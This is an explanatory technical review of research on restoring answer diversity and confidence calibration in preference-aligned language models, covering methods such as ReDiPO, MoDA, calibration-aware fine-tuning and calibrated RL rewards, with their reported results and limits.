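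Safety did not get measurably worse. The tests used direct harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, without jailbreaks. The share of requests that succeeded fell from 4.2% to 2.9% for Qwen, from 10.4% to 8.3% for OLMo and from 22.5% to 19.2% for Llama. These drops are within the margin of error, so they don't show an improvement. But ordinary DPO on the same Llama model raised the rate to 36.7%, so further preference training can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

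Samuel and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using OLMo. The full method scored 7.43 on NoveltyBench. Pairing answers at random lowered the score to 5.76, close to the aligned model's 5.57, and skipping the rewriting step lowered it to 6.64. Removing either the quality filter or the limit on reward differences lowered it only to about 7.2. Samuel and colleagues credit those two parts with protecting quality and safety, but the reported differences in quality and safety are too small to be sure of this.

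The paper's comparison of ReDiPO with prompting is also limited. System prompts that asked for unusual answers raised the three models' scores to only 3.75, 6.34 and 5.21, and the paper concludes that prompting cannot match ReDiPO. But it did not test prompts that ask for several answers at once, and asking for several answers produced most of the gain from Verbalized Sampling.

Another approach, diversified DPO (DDPO), keeps the existing pairs but gives more weight to those whose preferred answer is unusual. It was designed for creative writing with human-written stories. In a test by Samuel and colleagues on Qwen3-4B, it produced more distinct answers than ReDiPO (6.83 against 5.88), but chat quality was much lower (5.29 against 7.38) and 29.6% of harmful requests succeeded, against 7.5%. DDPO was trained on human stories and ReDiPO on model-written answers to the same prompts, so the weighting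 may not have caused the lower chat quality and safety.

ReDiPO comes close to a repair because it changes the model's default behaviour, works on prompts outside its training set and needs no extra computation when the model answers. It uses the base model only to prepare the training data.

### Why DivPO's gains did not carry over

Both teams began with the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the starting checkpoint cannot explain the Llama result. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of comparison. Lanchantin and colleagues emphasised the gain over DPO, while Samuel and colleagues measured change from the aligned model. On general chat, the original DivPO model used 46% more unique words than the DPO model and 4% more than the starting model. On NoveltyBench, the Llama model trained with DivPO gave 35% more distinct answers than the DPO model and 4% fewer than the starting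 model. The measures differ, but in both cases DivPO avoided most of the diversity loss caused by DPO and added little or no diversity to the starting model.

The way DivPO forms pairs may explain this. Its preferred answer is usually both rarer and better than the rejected one, so the model can lower the loss by learning about quality alone. The two answers in a ReDiPO pair are close in quality, which leaves diversity as the main difference. Diversity was also the main difference in DivPO's persona task, where all valid answers had equal rewards, and DivPO's largest gain came on that task. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

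Samuel and colleagues emphasise the pool of answers more, arguing that the aligned model no longer offers enough alternatives. Their experiments don't isolate the pool's effect, because they never ran ReDiPO with the aligned model's answers alone. They also don't make clear whether the DivPO runs could use the rewritten base answers. Diverse-NS and the persona task show that a model's own answers can be enough, at least for some kinds of variety.

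The training task matters too. In the retest by Deshpande and colleagues, training with DivPO on short stories produced no gain for Llama on personas. But *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which introduces MoDA, reports better results for DivPO on Qwen3-8B. After the model was trained on a mixture of ordinary instructions and open-ended questions, the average difference in meaning between its answers to NoveltyBench prompts rose from 0.224 to 0.380, and their quality rose slightly. That test measured distance in meaning instead of counting distinct answers, and it added a role number to the prompt for every method. The result still shows that DivPO can improve on an aligned model outside its training prompts. A fair comparison of DivPO and ReDiPO would apply both selection rules to the same pool and use the same tests.

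### MoDA: variety that a prompt switches on

More variety is unwelcome when a question has one right answer. MoDA, from September 2026, trains a model to vary its answers when the system prompt contains a short label such as "You are role 3". Without a label, the model is supposed to behave as usual.

During training, the model answers each prompt under six different role numbers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then compares the rewards within the group. Leaving out penalties for excessive length, switching languages and bad formatting, the reward for an answer is

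quality + λ · g · d.

Here d measures how much the answer differs in meaning from the most similar of the other five, and λ sets the weight of diversity. The gate g is 1 if the answer's reward-model score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a bad answer gets no credit for being unusual. The threshold depends on how well the original model did on the same prompt. When training rewarded diversity alone, accuracy on general benchmarks under the role labels fell to 10.7%.

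With reasoning switched off, the trained Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 attempts, up from 18. On held-out open-ended questions, the diversity of meaning in its answers rose from 0.132 to 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO. But diversity barely changed when the task was to propose a new scientific paper. With reasoning switched on, diversity on NoveltyBench tripled, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

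One published example shows how distance in meaning can mislead. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six answers were all different, but they included *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The model seems to have varied the title around the word "night", and some of these books fit the request less well than the original answer.

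The evidence that the model behaves as usual without a label comes from seven general benchmarks. Average accuracy on them rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, so the model's default behaviour did change, apparently for the better. Most of the gain came from two multiple-choice tests. On one of them, TruthfulQA, the original model scored 22.2% without reasoning and 64.9% with it, so part of the improvement may come from better handling of the answer format. Tests with one correct answer also don't measure whether open-ended answers became more varied without a label.

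In shorter training runs, the version with six roles reached a diversity of 0.257, and a version that used the same label every time reached 0.239. Adding role numbers to the untrained model gave only 0.145. Most of the gain therefore came from training with the diversity reward, and little came from using different roles. The model may have learned to vary its answers in general, in which case some of that variety could persist without the label.

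The experiments on MoDA and the other methods here were also limited to training models with between 4 and 13 billion parameters. Larger models can have the same fault, since GPT-4o scored just 1.2% for unique attributes on the persona task, but none of the experiments tried to correct it in a model that large.

As designed, MoDA is a workaround trained into the model. It requires no base model, and a company's software could add a random role number to creative requests without the user noticing. The model would then write only one answer per request, whereas Verbalized Sampling has to write several to offer one. MoDA would count as a repair only if answers also became more varied under ordinary prompts, which would partly defeat the purpose of the switch.

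## Calibration-aware fine-tuning: correcting confidence after alignment

The tendency to concentrate on one answer also distorts a model's confidence. A model that nearly always names California is repetitive, but one that gives a wrong diagnosis a probability of 95% can mislead anyone who relies on that number. Confidence is in one respect easier to correct than variety, because a developer can change the number without changing the answer. This also means that a model's calibration score can improve without the model becoming better informed.

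### Calibration and telling right answers from wrong ones

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of them, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (n_m/N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where bin m holds n_m of the N answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets six right, then gives ten with 60% confidence and gets five right. The gaps are 0.30 and 0.10, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.20.

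The standard correction is temperature scaling, which uses the same formula as sampling temperature but aims to make the reported probabilities more accurate. The developer chooses one temperature T using a set of questions with known answers, then applies it to every later question. When there are two possible answers, the method divides the log-odds by T. Suppose a model answers half its questions with 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right, and answers the other half with 60% confidence and gets 50% right. A confidence of 90% has log-odds of log 9, or about 2.20. Dividing by a T of 5.4 gives 0.41, which corresponds to 60%. The same division turns 60% into 52%. Confidence now matches accuracy in the first group and is two points too high in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.20 to about 0.01.

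The order of the answers has not changed, though, so the four wrong answers in the first group still have higher confidence than the five right ones in the second. Giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones is a separate ability, called discrimination. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

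| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (original) | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.295 |
| 60% and 52% (after scaling) | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.245 |
| 55% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.248 |

The last row has a perfect ECE because 11 of the 20 answers are right, but its confidence carries no information about any single answer. The scaled model is hardly better on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibration for models that judge other models' work, treats the Brier score as a main measure and ECE as a secondary one. It also warns that ECE depends on the choice of bins.

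### Why preference training might cause overconfidence

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute aligned models' overconfidence to the same amplification of majority preferences that narrows their answers. They argue that this amplification carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. Their plots clearly show the overconfidence, but they don't test whether the models that amplify preferences most are also the most overconfident, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

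Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why base models are calibrated. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Slightly lowering the probability of its top answer on those questions would reduce the prediction loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain, and support the rest of the argument with weaker proofs and experiments. Preference training optimises a different objective, so it need not preserve this calibration.

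### Two regimes

Xiao and colleagues correct the model after alignment instead of changing the alignment itself, since many people have access only to the final model. To determine when this can work without reducing accuracy, they consider the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. Its accuracy, a*, divides other models into two regimes.

A model with accuracy below a* is in the calibratable regime, where perfect calibration is possible without losing accuracy. The paper also proves that for any accuracy a, some model with that accuracy has a calibration error of at most 2·|a* − a|. If a* is 60%, for example, some model with 55% accuracy has an error of 0.10 or less. Models with accuracy above a* are in the non-calibratable regime. By definition, none of them is perfectly calibrated, so a developer has to trade calibration against accuracy.

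Nobody knows a* for any real model, and Xiao and colleagues call finding it an open problem. The impossibility is also weaker than it sounds, because a model that answers 83% of questions correctly could report 83% confidence in every answer it chooses, and the ECE of those answers would be zero. The regimes make more sense as a description of what fine-tuning tends to do, with light training reducing overconfidence and heavier training raising accuracy but bringing overconfidence back.

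### The training losses

The basic method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), shows the aligned model a multiple-choice question x and trains it to produce the correct letter y:

loss = −log π(y|x).

Cross-entropy loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With two options, a model that is 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an average loss of 0.98. Lowering its confidence to 60% cuts the loss to 0.67, even if the model picks the same answers.

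Despite the method's name, this loss has no explicit calibration term. Xiao and colleagues tried adding one, found similar results with and without it, and reported the version without it. The main results therefore come from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand exam questions.

The second method, regularized CFT, aims for higher accuracy. It also trains the model to predict the words of the question, which is supposed to teach it more about the subject. Because this makes the model overconfident again, the method adds a calibration term, which it computes afresh in each round:

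1. Sort the training questions into ten bins by the model's highest option probability.
2. Calculate the share of right answers in each bin.
3. Build a target for each question that gives the model's chosen option that share and divides the rest among the other options, keeping their order.
4. Train on the sum of the prediction loss and λ times the squared difference between the target and the model's probabilities.

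In the earlier example, the bin with 90% confidence and six right answers out of ten would have a target of 60%. Training on the calibration term alone reduced the Llama model's ECE to 0.0002, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. Training can therefore produce the same failure as the constant 55%.

### Lower error on familiar exams

The experiments used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Three were trained with DPO: a Tulu version of Llama 3.1, Olmo 2 and Mistral. The paper lists the fourth, Vicuna, as an RLHF model but describes its training only as fine-tuning on about 125,000 shared conversations, so the study may include no model trained with RLHF in the strict sense. Xiao and colleagues chose models with notably poor calibration and did not use the official Llama 3.1 8B, partly because its calibration was already decent. The results can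 therefore show whether the method works on overconfident models, but not how common overconfidence is.

The training set had 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science), and the test set had 2,000 others from the same sources. The out-of-domain test used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The table gives the ECE for the chosen answers.

| Model | Same exams: aligned | Scaled | CFT | ARC: aligned | Scaled | CFT |
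|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

CFT also raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points on the familiar exams and by 2 to 9 on ARC, which temperature scaling cannot do because it doesn't change which option a model chooses. Chat quality held up reasonably well. GPT-4 rated the CFT models' responses better than the original models' in 46% to 62% of direct comparisons.

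CFT's advantage over temperature scaling is less secure than it appears in the table. Classwise ECE, a second measure, covers the probabilities of all four letters instead of only the chosen one. On this measure, temperature scaling beat CFT for every model on the familiar exams. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 14 bins, CFT won five of the eight comparisons in the table instead of six, and the error of the scaled Olmo model on ARC dropped from 0.116 to 0.027. Because the choice of bins can change ECE this much, it is unwise to rank methods by small gaps in it.

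ARC is also an easy test of transfer, because its questions have the same format as the training questions and cover similar subjects to OpenBookQA.

Regularized CFT raised accuracy on the familiar exams to 60% for Vicuna and 83% to 85% for the others, with calibration errors between 0.047 and 0.099. A gain this large from 3,000 training questions is surprising, particularly as accuracy on ARC was no better than with plain CFT for three of the four models. Possible overlap between the training and test questions is worth checking. The calibration term contributed little. For every model except Vicuna, setting λ to 1 instead of 0 left the ECE almost unchanged and lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points.

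### What happens when the task changes

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes four of the people behind CFT, tested the same four models under a much larger change of task. They fitted one temperature on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and another on exam questions like those in the test, then measured ECE on the test questions.

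| Model | No correction | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| Olmo 2 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

For Llama, the fitted temperature was 2.18 on exams and 0.53 on Alpaca. A temperature below 1 makes a model more confident, so the Alpaca correction made an overconfident model even more overconfident. This is the clearest evidence that temperature scaling needs data from the task the model will be used for. With such data, it did very well and took less than a minute.

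CFT also did poorly in Jin and colleagues' study. Even when they trained and tested it on the same kinds of exam question, its ECE was about 0.24 for all four models. That was worse than no correction for every model but Mistral, and several times the calibration errors in the original paper. The most likely reason is that they used a learning rate 20 times higher, which fits the idea that heavier training brings overconfidence back. The study was hardly a fair test of the original recipe, but it does mean that CFT's success depends on careful settings, which a developer would need labelled questions to find.

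Jin and colleagues propose a replacement called CALM. It trains the model on correct answers while adjusting a scale and an offset for each token to make predictions on held-out inputs less certain. After training on Alpaca, CALM lowered the calibration error on exam questions for all four models. Mistral's error fell from 0.335 to 0.082, but its accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Over three runs, Mistral's average error was 0.149, with a standard deviation of 0.121. The table of chosen settings lists the same errors as the final results, so the team may have tuned CALM on the test questions. When exam questions were available for fitting, plain temperature scaling had a lower error than CALM for every model.

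Other kinds of recalibration also have trouble with transfer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence from how often a model's repeated answers agree. When the language of the questions changed, its main method had an average ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But when the maths tasks changed, a variant that did well on familiar data did worse than uncorrected token probabilities.

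### Answers without option letters

Most questions to a chatbot are open-ended, and a free-form answer has no single probability. The model might reply "Paris" or "It's Paris", and each wording has its own probability. One solution is to ask the same question many times and group the answers by meaning. If 14 of 20 answers name Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

Nakkiran and colleagues applied this measure to models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered with a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models were not. Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned in writing first, so preference training isn't the only cause of poor calibration. This agrees with the team's theory that a model will be well calibrated only if it can predict the distribution of its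 answers before it starts to write. A model usually can't do this when it still has to work through the problem.

Jin and colleagues used a similar measure to test whether training on one set of trivia questions, PopQA, improved calibration on another, TriviaQA. They drew 20 answers to each of 300 questions. These are the errors averaged over the four models:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
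| No correction | 0.085 |
| CFT, original weight on calibration | 0.133 |
| CFT, best weight for each model | 0.111 |
| CALM | 0.067 |

Even with its best settings, CFT did worse than the unmodified model in every case except Vicuna. The test had only 300 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The result still counts against assuming that CFT corrects a model's confidence in general because it succeeds on exam questions, although this test again used the higher learning rate.

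### Asking the model how sure it is

Another option is to have the model state its confidence in words or numbers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) proposed strategies for this specifically for models trained with human feedback. The approach works through a chat window and needs one answer instead of twenty.

Later tests found that simply asking a model how confident it is gives unreliable results. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) asked GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B for a confidence percentage with each answer. Before further training, both models were overconfident, and their percentages clustered around 85%, 90% and 95%.

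They then trained the models to state their confidence more accurately. For each training question, they sampled several answers and calculated the share that matched the most common one. They looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to give the most common answer with that accuracy as its confidence. After training, the model could give a useful confidence estimate with a single answer.

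On GSM8K's school maths problems, GPT-4.1 mini's ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The starting point was unusually poor. An overconfident model with an ECE of 0.75 gets at most a quarter of the questions right, so GPT-4.1 mini presumably had to answer without working through the problems. Across all three training domains, ECE fell by an average of 0.57 and AUC rose by 0.17, with little change in accuracy. The gains were smaller on new questions about medicine, law and common misconceptions.

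Reinforcement learning doesn't always make stated confidence less accurate. According to *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek-R1, stated their confidence more accurately than comparable instruction-tuned models. Models that only imitated written-out reasoning were often worse on factual questions. Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly during reinforcement learning.

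### When a corrected number is enough

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence levels, which is enough for some decisions. In the example with 20 answers, a rule that acts on any answer with at least 80% confidence would have triggered ten actions with the original model, four of them wrong, and none after scaling. But if a hospital sends the less confident half of the answers to a doctor, scaling makes no difference, because the doctor gets the same ten answers either way. Only better discrimination between right and wrong answers would improve that selection.

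A single temperature cannot change how a model ranks the options within each question or, when there are two options, how the questions rank by confidence. A related task shows how much this limit can matter. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) measures how closely a model's random outputs match a requested distribution, not whether its answers are right. For ten of twelve models, both fine-tuned versions matched the target better than the original did, even when the original used the best temperature for each prompt, chosen in hindsight. In theory, a temperature could reproduce the calibration gains of Soft Preference Learning on single-letter answers, so the same limit on changing rankings applies to those gains.

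By the five checks, temperature scaling is a workaround that needs labelled examples and a new fit for each task. CFT is closer to a repair. It changes the probabilities the model gives by default, needs no base model, adds no computation to each answer and keeps most of the chat quality. But the evidence in its favour comes from multiple-choice exams, and in free-form answers it mostly made calibration worse. Xiao and colleagues also report no AUC, so it is unclear whether CFT made the models' confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones or mainly lowered it on all answers.

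The training by Steyvers and colleagues comes closer, because the models became better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones (the AUC rose) while accuracy stayed the same. Some of that ability carried over to new subjects, but not reliably to a slightly different task, choosing which of two questions the model was more likely to answer correctly. Training on both tasks together produced broader gains, so developers who want a general repair will probably have to train confidence in several forms.

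## Calibrated rewards: training accurate confidence during reinforcement learning

Correcting a model's confidence after alignment does not remove the cause of its overconfidence. If the reward in RLHF favours confident answers, another round of preference training may undo the correction. Several groups have therefore changed the reward so that accurate confidence scores higher than unwarranted confidence.

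### Reward models favour high confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, regardless of quality. They took the prompts from RewardBench, a set of about 3,000, each with a better and a worse answer, and added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10. They then scored two copies of the same answer, one ending with a random rating from 7 to 10 and the other with a rating from 0 to 3. The copies were otherwise identical, so any difference in reward came from the confidence rating. The table shows how often the high-confidence copy scored higher.

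| Reward model | Better answers | Worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 97% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 2 7B, trained with DPO | 60% | 59% |

Rewarding high confidence makes sense when the answer is good. The bias is that worse answers also get a higher reward for high confidence, when low confidence would usually be more appropriate. In another test, the worse answer had a high confidence rating and the better answer had a low one. ArmoRM then ranked the better answer first in only 41% of pairs, down from 92% without ratings. A worse answer isn't always wrong, though, so high confidence may have been appropriate for some of them.

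*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey, reports that reward models treat wording in a similar way. In one study it describes, hedged statements received negative rewards, but plain statements scored higher than emphatic ones, so the models seem to penalize doubt rather than reward emphasis.

Unlike the bias towards familiar text, this one may not come from the raters. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence ratings. The reward models were probably extrapolating from other features of the answers people liked, so the experiment does not show that people themselves favour a "10" after a bad answer.

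The bias can damage calibration during training. Leng and colleagues ran PPO on Llama 3 8B with an uncorrected reward model and asked for a confidence rating in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. On an object-counting test, the trained model was right 66.3% of the time, with an ECE of 0.337 and an AUC of 0.5. These results are consistent with a model that gives every answer full confidence.

### Two changes to PPO

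Leng and colleagues' first method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before PPO begins. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, each with a high and a low confidence rating, the loss is

−log σ(r(A, high) − r(A, low)) − log σ(r(B, low) − r(B, high)).

One method trains the reward model to favour high confidence after good answers and low confidence after bad ones. It worked fairly well for a Llama reward model, which scored copies of the same answer with high and low confidence ratings. After retraining, it scored the low-confidence copy higher for 62% of the worse answers, up from 6%. Its ranking of answers without confidence ratings hardly changed.

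The alternative, PPO-C, keeps the reward model as it is. It removes the confidence rating, scores the answer alone, and compares that score r̂ with a running average r̄ of recent scores. With confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward becomes

r = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − r̄) · (s − 0.5).

If an answer scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For an answer one point below average, the signs reverse.

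Both methods use only learned human preferences, and neither needs to know which answers are correct. Leng and colleagues did use questions with known answers to test the results. Averaged over six test sets, with the models reasoning before they answered, the figures were:

| Training | Llama: ECE | AUC | Accuracy | Mistral: ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 58.3% | 0.34 | 0.57 | 61.8% |
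| Ordinary PPO | 0.30 | 0.58 | 64.4% | 0.34 | 0.56 | 63.4% |
| PPO-M | 0.26 | 0.57 | 66.1% | 0.27 | 0.60 | 63.5% |
| PPO-C | 0.21 | 0.58 | 65.8% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 64.3% |

Both methods lowered the calibration error without reducing accuracy. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, Llama got 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. The supervised model got 7.34, so PPO-M kept all of PPO's improvement in chat quality and PPO-C kept most of it.

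Two results in the table fit the paper's account less well. First, the paper describes ordinary PPO as making calibration worse, but it did not raise Llama's ECE on average. Llama's stated confidence was already near the maximum before PPO, and PPO made its answers more accurate, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. Second, Llama's AUC stayed the same, so the two methods achieved roughly what temperature scaling would.

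The PPO-C formula may be partly responsible. It is linear in the stated confidence, s, so a model that optimised it perfectly would always state 0% or 100%, depending on whether its answer was likely to score below or above average. PPO-M has a similar weakness, because its training pairs contrast only high and low ratings. Any intermediate confidence levels must come from training that stops short of the optimum.

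A version for DPO did better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. On Mistral, again with reasoning, it lowered the average ECE from 0.33 to 0.18 and raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.66. But ordinary DPO on the same extra data lowered the ECE to 0.24, so the confidence terms account for less than half of the ECE improvement.

### A reward that is highest for honest confidence

When an answer can be checked, a developer can do better than "high for good, low for bad". Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, start from the usual reward for reasoning models, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward takes no account of confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sure answer. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q with each answer and pays

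reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer.

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is

p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when q equals p, so stating the true probability earns the best average score. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The table gives the average reward for two levels of accuracy.

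| Stated confidence | 60% chance of being right | 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.20 when the stated confidence is 100% and 0.36 when it is 60%. The highest possible average reward is p², where p is the probability that the answer is right, so training still rewards accuracy. Raising accuracy from 60% to 80% increases this maximum from 0.36 to 0.64.

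Without the correctness term c, the reward would favor deliberately wrong answers. With the Brier term alone, a model that is right 60% of the time can average at best −0.24, while one that gives an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect 0. When c is added, the wrong answer still gets 0, but the honest attempt can average 0.36.

Some proper scoring rules fail here. If the logarithmic score, log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, replaces the Brier term, the honest 60% attempt earns about −0.07, less than the 0 that the sure failure again earns. Damani and colleagues prove that accuracy and calibration can be rewarded together if the scoring rule is bounded, but the logarithmic score is unbounded.

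Unlike ECE, this reward also favors discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right. If a model is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 20% of the time on the rest, stating 55% confidence on every question would receive an average reward of 0.30. Stating 90% on the first half and 20% on the second would receive 0.43.

### Results within and outside the training tasks

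Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. They used HotpotQA in one set of runs and maths problems in another. HotpotQA questions require facts from several paragraphs, and the team removed some of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model could often detect that evidence was missing. The model had not trained on the other question sets in the table.

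| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths: none (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths: correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

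On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness was right 63% of the time with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUC of 0.50, so its stated confidence was apparently near 100% almost every time. RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also raised the AUC to 0.69, and to 0.68 on the other tasks, so the model's confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as well as lower.

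The improvement in calibration transferred only partly to unfamiliar tasks. An average gap of 0.21 between confidence and accuracy is too large for most serious uses, and Damani and colleagues say that calibration error often remains high outside the training domain. The model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers when it answered the same question repeatedly. On maths, a separate classifier trained to predict whether answers were right matched RLCR's ECE and had a better AUC (0.78 against 0.67), but it did worse on unfamiliar tasks and requires running a second model.

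Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from having the model write about its uncertainty. Without that written analysis, the HotpotQA model's ECE was still only 0.09, and its answers took 113 tokens instead of 249. Giving the same analysis prompt to the model trained for correctness barely helped, leaving its ECE at 0.34.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) rightly qualifies the theory by noting that the reward supplies a correct incentive but does not guarantee that training will reach the optimum. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), several attempts to train an instruction-tuned Qwen3 14B with such a reward failed to change its confidence. Over 437 training steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers tuned these runs only lightly, but they started with a model that had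 already been through post-training, the most important case for repairing an aligned model, whereas Damani and colleagues started with a base model.

### Why correctness rewards leave models overconfident

An Amazon study suggests one reason why reinforcement learning can get stuck. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on questions with a fixed set of options. They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 examples of either common-sense questions or content moderation. Confidence here means the probability the model gives to the token that states its decision, not a percentage it writes out. These are averages over the three models:

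| Training | Accuracy, trained tasks | ECE | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.2% | 0.21 | 83.0% | 0.16 |
| Supervised | 81.4% | 0.06 | 85.0% | 0.07 |
| GRPO, correctness reward | 84.1% | 0.15 | 87.9% | 0.12 |
| GRPO, calibration-aware | 83.6% | 0.10 | 89.0% | 0.07 |

GRPO produced more accurate models, but supervised training produced better calibrated ones. GRPO lowered the ECE mostly by raising accuracy, since the models still assigned probabilities close to 100% to nearly all their decisions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the supervised models learned to answer directly while the GRPO models reasoned first. Nakkiran and colleagues had already found that written reasoning alone can worsen a base model's calibration.

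Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 answers per question from the starting models. In between 95% and almost 100% of the answers, the model gave its decision a probability above 0.99. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in its samples, and moderate confidence almost never appeared. When they replaced the reasoning behind a decision with reasoning that supported a different option, the decision changed in at least 92% of cases, and the new decision also had a probability near 100%. By the time the model writes "B", its reasoning already points to B, so the probability of the final token mostly measures how clearly the reasoning supports B.

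Their remedy trains the decision token separately. After a right answer, the target is 100% for the chosen option, and after a wrong one it is an equal probability for every option. GRPO trains the rest of the text as before. This kept GRPO's accuracy and removed much of the overconfidence, but the targets are too high on average. If a model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of two-option question, the average target for its chosen option is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50%, or 80%, so even perfect training would leave it overconfident. The excess is small when there are many options or accuracy is high, which may be why the method did so well on OpenBookQA, where Qwen3 8B had an ECE of 0.02.

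### Letting the user set the required confidence

Some users need a reliable answer more than a confidence percentage. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a project led by ByteDance's Seed research team, He, He and colleagues trained models to answer only when their chance of being right exceeds a target t given in the prompt. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If a model's probability of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p exceeds t.

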